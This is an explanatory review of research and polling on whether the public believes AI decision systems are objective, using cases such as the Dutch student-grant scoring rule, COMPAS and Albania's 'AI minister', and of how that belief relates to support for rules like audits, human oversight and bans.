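# How public beliefs about AI's objectivity affect support for AI regulation

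## What does it mean to call AI objective, and which rules are at stake?

Perceived objectivity is a person's belief that an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides without favouritism, prejudice or mood, whether or not it does. Many people hold this belief, while many others think that machines inherit the biases of the people who build them. The disagreement matters for regulation because courts and benefits offices already use computer systems to make decisions about people or recommend decisions to officials (algorithmic decision-making). Researchers in psychology, communication, sociology and political science have studied what the public believes about these systems and what rules it wants for them. Few have measured both in the same people, so most claims about how the belief affects support for particular rules are inferences from related measures.

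Some of the disagreement about whether AI is objective comes from the word itself. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, quotes both sides. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in 2017 that "there is no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm". These claims may not contradict each other, because Pichai and O'Neil may be talking about different properties.

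### Four meanings of "objective"

Someone who calls an AI system objective may mean that it has no personal interest or prejudice, that it treats similar cases the same way, that it is accurate, or that it is free of bias from its designers or data. Perceived objectivity, as defined above, is closest to the first two meanings, but surveys seldom establish which one respondents have in mind. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, participants rated how "objective" the chatbot's answers seemed on a single seven-point question, so a rating of seven could reflect any of the four meanings.

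A system can be objective in one sense and far from objective in another, as a Dutch student grant shows. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency, DUO, used a simple scoring rule to pick out students who might be falsely claiming to live away from their parents, which entitled them to a grant. The rule gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on the type of course, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. A score of 60 or more put a student in the high-risk group, and staff then followed instructions about whom to investigate. The scoring itself involved no personal interest in the result, and two students with the same three traits always got the same score.

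In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) sorted about 215,000 of the students from 2014 into three clusters by how the rule treated them. The rule labelled half the students in the most-flagged cluster high risk, and an estimated 41% of that cluster had a non-European migration background. In the least-flagged cluster, 3% were labelled high risk and an estimated 10% had such a background. (The migration figures are estimates because the auditors had only aggregate statistics on origin.) Vocational students and students who live near their parents are more likely to have a non-European migration background, so seemingly neutral traits acted as proxies for origin. European law calls this indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It went unnoticed for over ten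 years, during which DUO scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced €61 million in compensation.

So the rule was disinterested and consistent but still biased. Its accuracy is hard to judge because the auditors had true outcomes only for the 3,179 students whom staff had checked by hand.

The choice of three traits was enough to produce this result, without sophisticated AI or prejudiced training data. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues more generally that design choices can bias an algorithm independently of its data, and warns that institutions can exploit the appearance of neutrality. Its example is the formula used to grade British school-leavers in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their A-level exams. The formula's defenders tried to pass it off as neutral because it was mathematical. *The Neutrality Fallacy*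 (2024) adds that bias can come from the policy for acting on a prediction, as well as from the data or the model.

Phillips-Brown goes further and argues that neutrality is impossible for most of the algorithmic systems that matter. On his definition, a system is neutral only if no values outside its own aim play a role in its results. A search engine aims at relevance, but relevance has several dimensions, such as how informative a page is and how well known its subject is. The aim doesn't determine how to weigh them, so an outside value must. Risk scoring requires a similar judgment. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that someone must decide whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending counts as high risk, and that this choice determines how many harmless people the tool flags and how many dangerous ones it misses. No dataset can determine the right threshold.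 Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is a "red herring", neither fair nor unfair in itself. That may be right as ethics, but the belief that AI is neutral could still affect votes and policy preferences, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### The machine heuristic, mechanical objectivity and task objectivity

Communication researchers explain the belief that AI is objective through the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that machines perform in machine-like ways, such as fairly, efficiently or rigidly. In *Machine heuristic* (2024), Yang and Sundar built a scale to measure it. They drew candidate questions from their own definition of the concept and an open-ended survey of 270 people. They then put those questions to 448 people and used exploratory factor analysis to find which answers rose and fell together. Finally, they used confirmatory factor analysis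 to check whether the same structure held among another 411 people. The surveys produced a seven-item scale and six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

"Fair" is only one of the six. A person can rely heavily on the machine heuristic because machines seem expert and quick, without having any particular view about their fairness, and "rigid" is more likely a criticism in a benefits office. A study that links the machine heuristic to support for AI in government therefore comes close to testing perceived objectivity but does not test it directly. People's views of other humans matter too. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI* (2024), a study of content moderation on social media, found that users who distrust other humans tend to be more positive toward machines, so some apparent trust in AI is probably distrust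 of humans.

Sociologists have an older concept, mechanical objectivity, which bases fairness on the impersonal application of rules. An outcome is objective in this sense if it involved nobody's judgement and anyone following the rules would have reached it. Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, traces the idea through Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials apply binding rules without regard for persons. Machines fit this ideal easily because, unlike human officials, they need no self-discipline to stick to a rule. Schenk separates mechanical objectivity from questions of bias and reliability. A bank rule that refuses life insurance to every woman over 60, an example from *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018), is consistent but discriminatory. Schenk contrasts the mechanical ideal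 with empathic understanding, the capacity to share what another person feels and grasp why they acted, by which standard a judge who only applies rules is heartless.

Task objectivity is a belief about the job, not directly about the machine. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. When the researchers made a task seem more objective, both trust in algorithms and use of them rose for that task. Their four online lab studies had more than 1,400 participants and their two field studies more than 56,000, but these were consumers, and nobody asked them about legislation. The public may accept AI more readily for checking an income threshold than for choosing a criminal sentence, since the first looks like arithmetic, but this is an inference from the consumer findings. If it holds,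 two people with identical views of AI may want different rules because they disagree about what judging involves.

### What AI does in courts and benefits offices

The best-studied use of AI in criminal courts is risk-assessment software, which scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. American judges see these scores when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. Most of the tools are simpler than the label "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe formulas that add up a few weighted factors, such as age and criminal record, and they could identify only one real-world system built on advanced machine learning. The tools predict moderately well. In a review of six pretrial instruments, scores on the usual measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Courts also use AI, or have proposals to use it, for sorting cases, searching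 and summarising documents, transcription and drafting. Enthusiasts have proposed fully autonomous AI judges, but no judiciary had installed one when Schenk wrote in 2025.

Benefits offices use algorithms to help decide who qualifies and to flag suspected fraud. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes an eligibility system that guides officials in matching applicants with benefits such as social housing and counts as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The Dutch government's SyRI system searched for welfare fraud until a court ruled in 2020 that the legislation behind it breached the right to privacy. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), Austria's public employment service has had an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers based partly on gender and care duties.

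### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in parts of the United States, is the standard example of contested neutrality. It does not take race as an input. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the results for 7,214 defendants. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants high risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7% of white defendants low risk, against 28.0% of Black defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), answered that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, since similar proportions of high-risk Black and white defendants reoffended. ProPublica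 had itself found that about 60% of high-risk defendants in each group did so.

Both sides had their numbers right, as an example can show. Suppose a tool catches 60% of future reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In a group of 100 where 50 will reoffend, it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, so 40% of those who will not reoffend are wrongly flagged. In a group of 100 where 20 will reoffend, it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, so only 10% of those who will not reoffend are wrongly flagged. As long as recorded reoffending differs between groups, no imperfect tool can equalise all three of these rates at once, so someone has to choose which to equalise.

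The dispute over that choice has continued. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the US federal courts, blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the data that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but correcting it barely changed the false-positive rates central to the story. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson's observation that most researchers do not measure racial bias by unequal false-positive rates. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing in July 2016, two months after ProPublica's investigation appeared. A survey respondent who has heard of COMPAS could reasonably think it biased or fair, depending on which of these accounts they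 had seen.

### The rules the public might support

Six kinds of rule recur in the debate. The Dutch student grant makes the differences between them concrete.

| Rule | What it requires | In the student-grant case |
|---|---|---|
| Free deployment | Nothing beyond ordinary law | The score alone could cost a student the grant |
| Human oversight | A person reviews the system's output and can overrule it | Staff carried out the checks, but followed instructions tied to the score |
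| Right to a human decision | An affected person can insist that a human decide or reconsider | A student who objected could have an official look at the case afresh |
| Bias audit | Someone, often an outside body, tests whether the system treats groups differently | Auditors would compare how often the rule flagged each group |
| Disclosure | The office tells people that it uses a system, and on what basis | Students would learn that course, age and address raised their score |
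| Ban | The office may not use AI for the decision | DUO would have to select students by some other method |

This suggests that human oversight is weaker than it sounds, since the discrimination continued even though people stood between the score and the student throughout. American judges do seem to exercise discretion. In the first randomised field trial of a risk-assessment tool, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. But a person who can overrule a machine can also bring back the prejudice it was meant to remove. In Virginia, judges often departed from the tool's sentencing advice, and these departures tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants.

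Audits and disclosure depend on each other, though they have separate rows in the table. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Holstege and colleagues note that auditors in general often lack access to data and are not always required to publish. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which auditors tested a Latin American child-welfare score for bias. The score's stated purpose was to give an "objective picture" of which children needed help. At the chosen cut-off, it missed roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Bans can also be narrower than they look. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen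 Borgesius (2021) stress that the ruling against SyRI applies to the circumstances of that case and that little can be concluded from it about automated fraud detection in general.

A belief about AI's objectivity doesn't determine which of these rules someone will support. Someone who thinks AI has no prejudices may still want the right to a human decision, so that a person who understands their circumstances can hear their case. Someone convinced that the data are biased may prefer an audit to a ban if they think the officials who would otherwise decide are worse. A poll that offers only "allow" or "prohibit" won't capture most of these differences.

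### How researchers test the link

The clearest evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a short scenario and compare their answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording.

Between 2021 and 2023, Schenk asked 793 students in Zurich and Lucerne to judge an AI that decides on its own whether to convict someone of an assault causing minor injury. He varied whether the AI always reached the same decision when the course of events was the same, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students rated all four combinations in random order, so he was mainly comparing ratings by the same person. On a five-point scale of how permissible the practice was, consistency raised the rating by 0.26 points and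 empathy by 0.45.

This study directly tests one meaning of objectivity, consistency, and its outcome is close to a policy preference, since one of the two questions asked whether the AI "should not be allowed to make decisions about the conviction". It does not directly address the absence of prejudice, audits or appeals. The students were also responding to an imaginary AI that they were told was consistent. Telling them this is different from changing what they believe about the AI in their own courts, which is what matters if public opinion shifts.

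A conjoint experiment can test more features at once. Respondents choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. A researcher might show people two fraud-detection systems that differ in error rate, whether an official signs off, whether an outside body audits them and whether claimants can appeal. From thousands of such choices, she can estimate how much an audit raises a system's chance of being picked and whether a right to appeal makes up for a higher error rate. The method suits comparing rules because real policies combine several features and people have to trade one safeguard against another. Like the vignette experiment, it records what people say about hypothetical cases.

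Polls give weaker evidence about causes than experiments do. Suppose a poll finds that people who call AI unbiased are also more supportive of using it in benefits offices. The belief may have produced the preference, or a general liking for technology or a bad experience with a caseworker may have produced both. The preference may also have produced the belief through motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in a way that protects what one already believes. For example, a person who wants quicker, cheaper welfare decisions has a reason to think the software is fair. Statistical controls can rule out some of these explanations, but only those involving things the pollster measured. The advantage of a good poll is that its sample resembles the whole population, which a few hundred Swiss students do not.

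## How many people think AI is neutral, and compared with whom?

In 2018, 40% of Americans thought that computer programs could make decisions free from human bias. In a large European survey published the following year, only 16% said they would rather have algorithms than humans judge them, because algorithms are more objective. The gap probably has more to do with the questions than with differences between Americans and Europeans. Someone who thinks an unbiased program is possible may still not want one to judge them, and would count towards the 40% but not the 16%. Most polls on AI's neutrality also leave out an important factor, which is how biased people think the human alternative is.

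### Polls from 2018 to 2020

Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018) reports a survey of 4,594 American adults, who were asked whether computer programs can be free of bias or will always reflect the biases of the people who designed them. 58% said programs will always reflect those biases. Half of adults under 30 thought bias-free programs were possible, compared with 34% of those aged 50 and over.

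The question was about whether unbiased programs are possible. Anyone who thinks the programs in use are already unbiased must also think such programs can exist, so 40% is roughly a ceiling on the share of Americans who thought programs in general were unbiased in 2018. The true share was presumably lower. The wording also attributed all bias to designers, so respondents who worried about skewed records, or about where officials set a threshold, had to express that worry through a statement about designers.

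The researchers also described four real uses of algorithms and asked people to explain in their own words why each was acceptable or not. Neutrality came up less often than the 58–40 split might suggest. One of the four was a score that helps decide whether to release a prisoner on parole. Of the 42% who accepted it, about one in ten (about 4% of everyone surveyed) said it would be fairer and less biased than the current system. Of the 56% who rejected it, 9% (about 5% of everyone surveyed) mentioned unfair bias or profiling. Opponents more often objected that every case is different (26%), or that people can change and the program may lack good information about them (25%).

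These shares are probably too low, because people answering open-ended questions don't think to write down every reason they hold. Still, the shares give some reason to doubt that beliefs about bias drive most opinion on such tools. Pew Research Center asked the same people about bias and acceptability but reported the answers separately, so the link between them remains an inference.

In a 2019 survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh for the Bertelsmann Foundation in Germany, 16% of respondents chose a statement that began "I prefer that algorithms judge me instead of humans" and gave as the reason that algorithms decide more objectively and treat everyone the same. The alternative, chosen by 64%, began "Algorithms might be objective, but I feel uneasy" and ended with a preference for humans. The remaining fifth chose neither. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and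 colleagues, 2024) reproduces the survey's wording.

Both statements allow that algorithms may be objective. Someone who thought algorithms were badly biased couldn't say so, and would most likely have picked the statement that mentions unease. The 64% therefore mixes people who doubt that algorithms are objective with people who accept it but still want a human, so we can't tell from the survey how many Europeans thought algorithms were neutral. It does show that believing algorithms are objective isn't enough to make most people want one to judge them.

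Another question in the same survey comes closer to measuring the belief that AI is neutral. When Grzymek and Puntschuh asked what people associated with algorithms, 27% chose efficient decisions and 25% accurate ones, but only 11% chose fair ones. Just 6% found it acceptable for a computer to pre-select job candidates on its own.

### Removing officials' biases as a reason to use algorithms

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed people in Canada in 2019 and in 15 European countries in March and April 2020. They told respondents that governments might use algorithms instead of human decision-makers, for example to choose whose tax return to audit or who should come first on a hospital waiting list. They then asked whether each of eight reasons for doing this was acceptable, including "to make sure decisions are not influenced by officials' biases".

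Of the 16,911 people who gave complete answers, a majority accepted each reason except making decisions faster, which 47% accepted. The accepted reasons included the one about officials' biases, and 64% accepted reducing fraud against the government. These figures are cautious because the researchers counted "not sure" as a refusal. Opinion was quite polarised, with 19% accepting all eight reasons and another 19% accepting none. Country made little difference once the researchers allowed for age, education, gender and income.

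A respondent can think that removing officials' biases is an excellent reason to use an algorithm and still doubt that any algorithm would remove them. The survey therefore directly measures support for algorithmic government with a stated aim, but gives only indirect evidence of whether people see algorithms as objective. The survey is useful, though, because that aim implies a comparison with human officials. A majority accepted algorithms for that purpose about a year after the Bertelsmann survey, in which most people preferred human judges. The samples and questions differ, but the two results are compatible, because people may like the idea of less biased officials more than the idea of a computer judging them personally.

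Political views affected which reasons people accepted, but not how many. Respondents on the right accepted more of the five reasons about efficiency, such as cost and speed. Respondents on the left accepted more of the three about fairness, which covered the effects of recipients' identities and officials' biases. People with populist, anti-elite attitudes accepted fewer of the fairness reasons. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that populists may care less about whether government is fair, particularly to minorities. Another possibility is that people who distrust the elite also distrust the algorithms the elite buys. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second would count against the idea that distrust of officials makes people trust machines.

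In the American survey, younger people were more likely to think that unbiased programs are possible, but in the European and Canadian data, older people accepted more reasons for using algorithms. The oldest respondent accepted about one more reason out of eight than the youngest, with other characteristics held equal. If belief in neutrality were the main source of support, one would expect both to be higher in the same age groups. The surveys come from different countries and years, so this is only a hint.

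### Polls from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent American figure comes from YouGov (2026), which asked 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. About a third trusted it a great deal (8%) or a fair amount (24%), while more than half answered "not much" (27%) or "not at all" (29%), and 12% weren't sure.

The difference between 40% in 2018 and 32% in 2026 isn't evidence of a decline, because the surveys asked different questions. Trusting AI to be unbiased goes further than thinking an unbiased program is possible, so the 2026 figure should be lower even if nobody had changed their mind. The phrase "computer programs" may also have made people in 2018 think of scoring formulas, whereas "AI" in 2026 probably makes them think of chatbots.

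In the same poll, more Americans trusted AI to provide accurate information (47%) and to create original ideas (38%) than to make unbiased decisions. The fewest (23%) trusted it to make ethical decisions. "Objective" can mean accurate or free from prejudice, among other things. The public seems to distinguish these two meanings to some extent, since trust in AI to be accurate was 15 points higher than trust in it to be unbiased.

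None of those questions mentions humans. The polling company Ipsos has handled this better with two matching statements, one about trusting AI not to discriminate or show bias toward any group of people, and the other about trusting people not to do so. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) tracks agreement with both from 2022 to 2025. With both answers, an analyst can distinguish respondents who distrust AI in particular from those who distrust everybody.

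Trusting AI to show no bias toward *any* group is a strict standard. In 2026, 38% of Britons did so, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, which describes them as less confident than many other publics. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports a similar figure for New Zealand, where 40% trusted AI to be free from bias. These figures alone don't show whether people in either country think AI is more biased than the recruiter or caseworker it would replace, because a person could distrust both.

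Other recent surveys compare AI directly with humans, but on ability rather than neutrality. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, from July 2026, found that 44% of Americans thought AI was better than humans at answering factual questions and 18% thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% thought AI was better and 28% thought it was worse, while on creativity more people favored humans. Americans who use AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on all three. These results don't show whether heavy users also think AI is less prejudiced than humans.

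Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza asked people in 2026 to place decision-makers on a nine-point scale from "feeling" to "reason". Respondents placed AI at 8.35 and a typical human at 4.33, according to PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* This is strong evidence that people think AI decides without being swayed by mood, but much weaker evidence that they think it decides without favouritism or prejudice, since a logical system can still apply a discriminatory rule. That difference may explain how people can see AI as almost purely rational while only a third of Americans trust it to be unbiased, though different people answered the two questions.

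Acceptance of AI as a decision-maker is also low in 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports this pattern among US adults surveyed in the summer. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that most people remain sceptical of AI in public services. In Britain, 64% rejected the use of AI to filter job applications in a YouGov poll covered in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI to screen*. These findings are about acceptance, and as in the Bertelsmann survey, some of the people who want a human in charge may think that AI is perfectly neutral.

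### What happens when people rate human recruiters first

Florian Stoeckel, Ben Lyons, Adrienn Ujhelyi and Monika Kovács surveyed more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom through YouGov's online panels. They asked each person how likely they were to face discrimination in hiring for a public-sector job if AI did the selecting, and how likely if human recruiters did. The researchers randomly varied which question came first. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they collected the data.

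The University of Exeter's 2026 press release *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who rated human recruiters before AI were less concerned about discrimination, both by AI and by human recruiters, than people who rated AI first.

Both shifts favoured AI, as we would expect if people who make the comparison tend to conclude that recruiters are more likely to discriminate. If they had thought AI was more likely to discriminate, rating it first should have made recruiters look better. This interpretation is an inference from the direction of the two effects, but it fits Stoeckel's view that people fall back on general assumptions about computers when they judge AI, which is consistent with the machine heuristic.

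This result affects how to read every poll above. On this evidence, a pollster who asks only about AI will record more worry about bias than one who asks about human recruiters first. A figure such as YouGov's 32% therefore describes how people feel about AI when nobody has reminded them of the human alternative. In an actual debate over a hiring or benefits system, somebody usually raises that comparison.

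The size of the effects is less clear, because neither that press release nor its companion, the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, gives a figure. With more than 5,000 people in each group, a difference of two or three percentage points would pass a standard significance test, so "a significant effect" could be a small one. The direction of the effects is also more certain than how widely they apply, since the questions concerned only one kind of decision, public-sector hiring, and the respondent's own risk of discrimination.

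The releases also do not describe any question about policy. Stoeckel suggests that the shift could increase voters' pressure on governments to rely more on algorithms, which is plausible, but the experiment did not measure this. He also warns that people who want AI accepted could emphasize the failings of human officials without showing that a particular system is fair. The study directly tests whether beliefs about AI's bias depend on what it is compared with, but any effect on support for regulation is an inference.

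### Does distrust of officials feed belief in AI?

If people judge AI by comparison with human decision-makers, those with good reason to distrust the humans should be the most willing to accept a machine. The best-known evidence comes from Miller and Keiser's survey experiment on red-light cameras in the United States, which replace a police officer's decision with an automatic one. According to a summary by Sidhu and colleagues, Black respondents were significantly more supportive of the cameras than white respondents, specifically when the researchers had first drawn attention to racial representation in the local police force. The study is unusually relevant because it measured support for an actual government use of automation. The natural explanation is that the camera seemed fairer than the officer, but that is an interpretation of the pattern.

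The 2018 American survey shows that this doesn't generalise to all algorithms. Pew Research Center found that 45% of Black respondents and 47% of Hispanic respondents thought an automated personal finance score would be fair to consumers, compared with 25% of white respondents. But 61% of Black respondents expected a parole score to be unfair, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic respondents. A general belief that machines are neutral, or that they are biased, can't account for both results. People's views seem to depend on which institution is using the tool and what information goes into it. Unlike a junction camera, a parole score compares prisoners with people whom courts have already convicted, so someone who thinks the courts are biased has little reason to expect the score to be free of that bias.

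Outside policing, Bigman and colleagues studied medical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic. In four studies with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore, they found that emphasising racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes made people more inclined to prefer an algorithm. Castelo found that people are less averse to algorithms when they see the humans involved as corrupt. These findings are consistent with the red-light experiment, but they concern preferences between decision-makers, and people may prefer the algorithm more out of despair about humans than confidence in the machine.

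In *OK computer*, Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons used real money to measure how much workers on an online platform would pay to be evaluated by a human or an algorithmic recruiter. Although both recruiters had the same information, workers thought the human was more prone to error and gave more weight to personal characteristics. This is close to believing that the algorithm is more objective than a human.

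The hardest test for the distrust explanation is a redistribution game in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024). The researchers expected people to prefer that a human make a moral decision about money, but to choose an algorithm if the human might be biased. Participants first earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (an intelligence-test puzzle). The experimenters then paired them up, and each member chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. If they disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

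The human decision-maker was an uninvolved participant who received a flat fee and whose only instruction was to "make a fair decision". The algorithm drew on an earlier survey in which 506 people from Britain and Germany had decided what would be fair, and it chose each option with a probability equal to the share of respondents who had chosen it. For example, when one player had earned 100 effort tokens and the other none, 76.48% of respondents had left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76.48%. Participants knew that the algorithm followed the decisions of several hundred people, but not the details.

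To create a possible source of bias, Chugunova and Luhan had everyone choose between two paintings at the start. Even a trivial choice like this is known to make people favour others who chose the same picture. In one version of the experiment, nobody learned anyone else's choice. In the other, both players and the human decision-maker knew all the choices, so a player might expect the human to favour or disfavour them.

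People chose the algorithm in 63.25% of cases when the paintings were secret and 63.89% when they were public, a negligible difference. Even players whose opponent shared the human's taste in paintings, and who therefore had the most to fear from favouritism, chose the algorithm only 64.63% of the time. So most people preferred the algorithm, contrary to the researchers' expectation, but not because the human might be biased.

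This result isn't enough to reject the distrust explanation. Shared taste in paintings is a weak basis for prejudice compared with race or corruption, and Chugunova and Luhan say their design tests the lower bound of the effect. With 212 participants, the study could reliably detect only medium or larger effects. Nearly all the participants were students, and their average age was about 26. They also chose between one stranger and the pooled judgement of several hundred people, so some may have picked the algorithm because it reflected many people's views. The researchers found no sign that attitudes to risk explained the preference, which is some evidence against this possibility but doesn't rule it out.

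The questionnaire at the end includes measures of both belief and choice from the same people, which is rarer. Participants who thought it easy for humans to be unbiased were more likely to pick the human, and those who thought it hard were more likely to pick the algorithm. The estimate falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so it is suggestive at most, and motivated reasoning could explain the correlation. Still, general beliefs about human bias seem to have been linked to the choice, even though the painting manipulation had no effect. Perhaps people already have a settled view of how fair humans are, and a hint about one stranger's taste in art isn't enough to change it.

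After seeing what had happened to their money, participants rated each decision for fairness and for how happy they were with it. They were slightly more satisfied when a human had decided, whatever the decision was. They most disliked redistributions that did not follow a recognisable principle of fairness, such as equal shares or rewarding merit. Many would call the algorithm objective, since it had no stake and no favourites, but 13% of its decisions followed no such principle, against 3% of the humans' decisions, because it drew separately for each kind of token.

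This suggests that people may choose a decision-maker for its impartiality and still not accept its decisions. A government could win support for an algorithm by promising impartiality, then lose some of that support once the algorithm starts making decisions. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from an online game in which participants won less than nine euros on average and did not vote on any rule.

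Across the experiments, reminders of a real and familiar injustice, such as racial imbalance in the police or inequality in hospitals, seem to raise the appeal of automation, while an invented bias had no such effect in the redistribution game. This is narrower than the claim that distrust of officials produces belief in AI. Distrust can also extend to the algorithm itself, which would fit the Black respondents' view of the parole score and perhaps the populists' lack of enthusiasm for using algorithms to fix officials' biases.

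### Albania's "AI minister"

The Albanian government mainly cites human corruption to justify an AI system. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as a minister for public procurement. He promised that public tenders, long a source of corruption scandals, would become "100% free of corruption".

The promise appeals to one meaning of objectivity, the absence of personal interest. Software has no relatives to favour and gains nothing from a bribe. But people write the criteria for a tender, supply the documents and maintain the system, and each of them can have an interest in who wins. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Albanians who distrust their politicians could reasonably see Diella either as a way round them or as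 something else they control.

Rama's slogan suggests what he expected voters to find believable, but it doesn't measure what they believe. If Castelo's finding carries over, the slogan should work better in Albania than in a country where people think officials are honest. It is also a clear case of the tactic Stoeckel warns about, because it persuades mainly by pointing to the failings of human officials and doesn't show that the system is fair. A government that calls its software incorruptible will find it awkward to add an outside audit or a right of appeal later, because either would concede that the software can go wrong. Whether Albanians who accept the slogan would see less need for those safeguards is an open question, and answering it would take a survey that measured both belief in the slogan and support for the safeguards.

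## Do people who think AI is neutral want it in the courts?

Albania's government presents AI as an incorruptible alternative to dishonest officials. In American courts the comparable complaint is unequal justice, and a large minority of Americans have told pollsters they would prefer an AI judge. There is less evidence that they want one because they think AI is neutral. Most of the relevant experiments measure how fair or competent an AI judge seems, not whether people think it is free of favouritism and prejudice, so the link between believing AI is neutral and supporting its use in court is mostly an inference. The link looks real but weak, since many people who think AI could reduce bias still don't want it to judge them.

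### Demand for AI judges in the Harris Poll

The strongest evidence of demand for AI judges comes from the Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* (2023), which surveyed 2,002 Americans from 31 March to 4 April. Of these, 79% agreed that courts don't provide equal justice to all, even though they try to be impartial, and 58% knew someone whom a court had treated unfairly. The survey also found that 43% agreed with a statement that began "I would prefer an AI judge rather than a human one".

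The press release also describes these people as believing that an AI judge would be more likely to give a fair sentence, but the statement they agreed with doesn't mention fairness. Someone could prefer an AI judge because it would be quicker. In separate questions, 62% said AI could prevent long waits for hearings, 60% that it could counter human error and bias, and 59% that it could provide more equitable sentences.

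If 60% of respondents thought AI could counter error and bias but only 43% preferred an AI judge, at least 17% of all respondents thought AI could do this but did not say they wanted one. That is at least 28% of those who thought AI could counter error and bias. The true share could be much higher, because the press release doesn't report how far the two groups overlap.

The 43% is probably an overestimate. People tend to agree with statements in polls, and this one was not paired with an opposing statement. Far fewer people preferred algorithms as judges in the Bertelsmann Foundation's European survey, which did offer an alternative. If Harris Poll respondents were asked about biased courts before they were asked about AI judges, the comparison effect that Stoeckel and his colleagues found in their hiring study would also have raised the figure.

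The share of Americans who think courts are unfair depends heavily on wording too. In the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts 2024*, a December 2024 survey of 1,000 registered voters, 47% agreed that their state's courts provide equal justice to all and 47% disagreed, far below the 79% in 2023. The 2023 question covered courts in general, and Libby Rodney, the Harris Poll's chief strategy officer, thought anger at recent Supreme Court rulings, such as the one overturning *Roe v. Wade*, might have spread to the whole system.

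The biases people had in mind also matter. The most common complaints in 2023 were that courts favour the ultra-wealthy (55%) and celebrities (54%). Fewer said that courts favour white people (37%) or are biased against Black people (35%). An AI that was never given a defendant's name or wealth might well seem like a remedy for favouritism towards the rich and famous. But 49% said that courts are biased against people with prior offences, and criminal record is one of the main inputs to risk-assessment tools. Someone with that complaint could like the idea of an AI judge but object to the software that courts actually use.

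The closest recent polls, by YouGov and Rutgers in 2026, found Americans wary of AI's decisions in general. Neither included the 2023 question, so they can't show whether support for AI judges has changed since then.

### What people expect a computer judge to do

Preferring an AI judge might make sense if people expect it to stick to the evidence. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) tested what Americans expect, using six experiments with 2,664 participants. In the first four, a bus had killed a woman's dog and the Blue Bus Company was on trial. The evidence was always limited. In one version, it was either a witness who said the bus was blue and was right 85% of the time, or the fact that the company ran 85% of the buses in the area. Participants then predicted how a human judge and an "autonomous computer system"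 would rule.

In all six experiments, participants thought the computer was more likely than the human to base its decision on the available evidence. In the second experiment, they rated the likelihood of a ruling against the company on a seven-point scale, at 5.30 for the computer and 4.61 for the human judge. Participants who imagined being the judge gave 4.36, so people expected the computer to be harsher than they would be.

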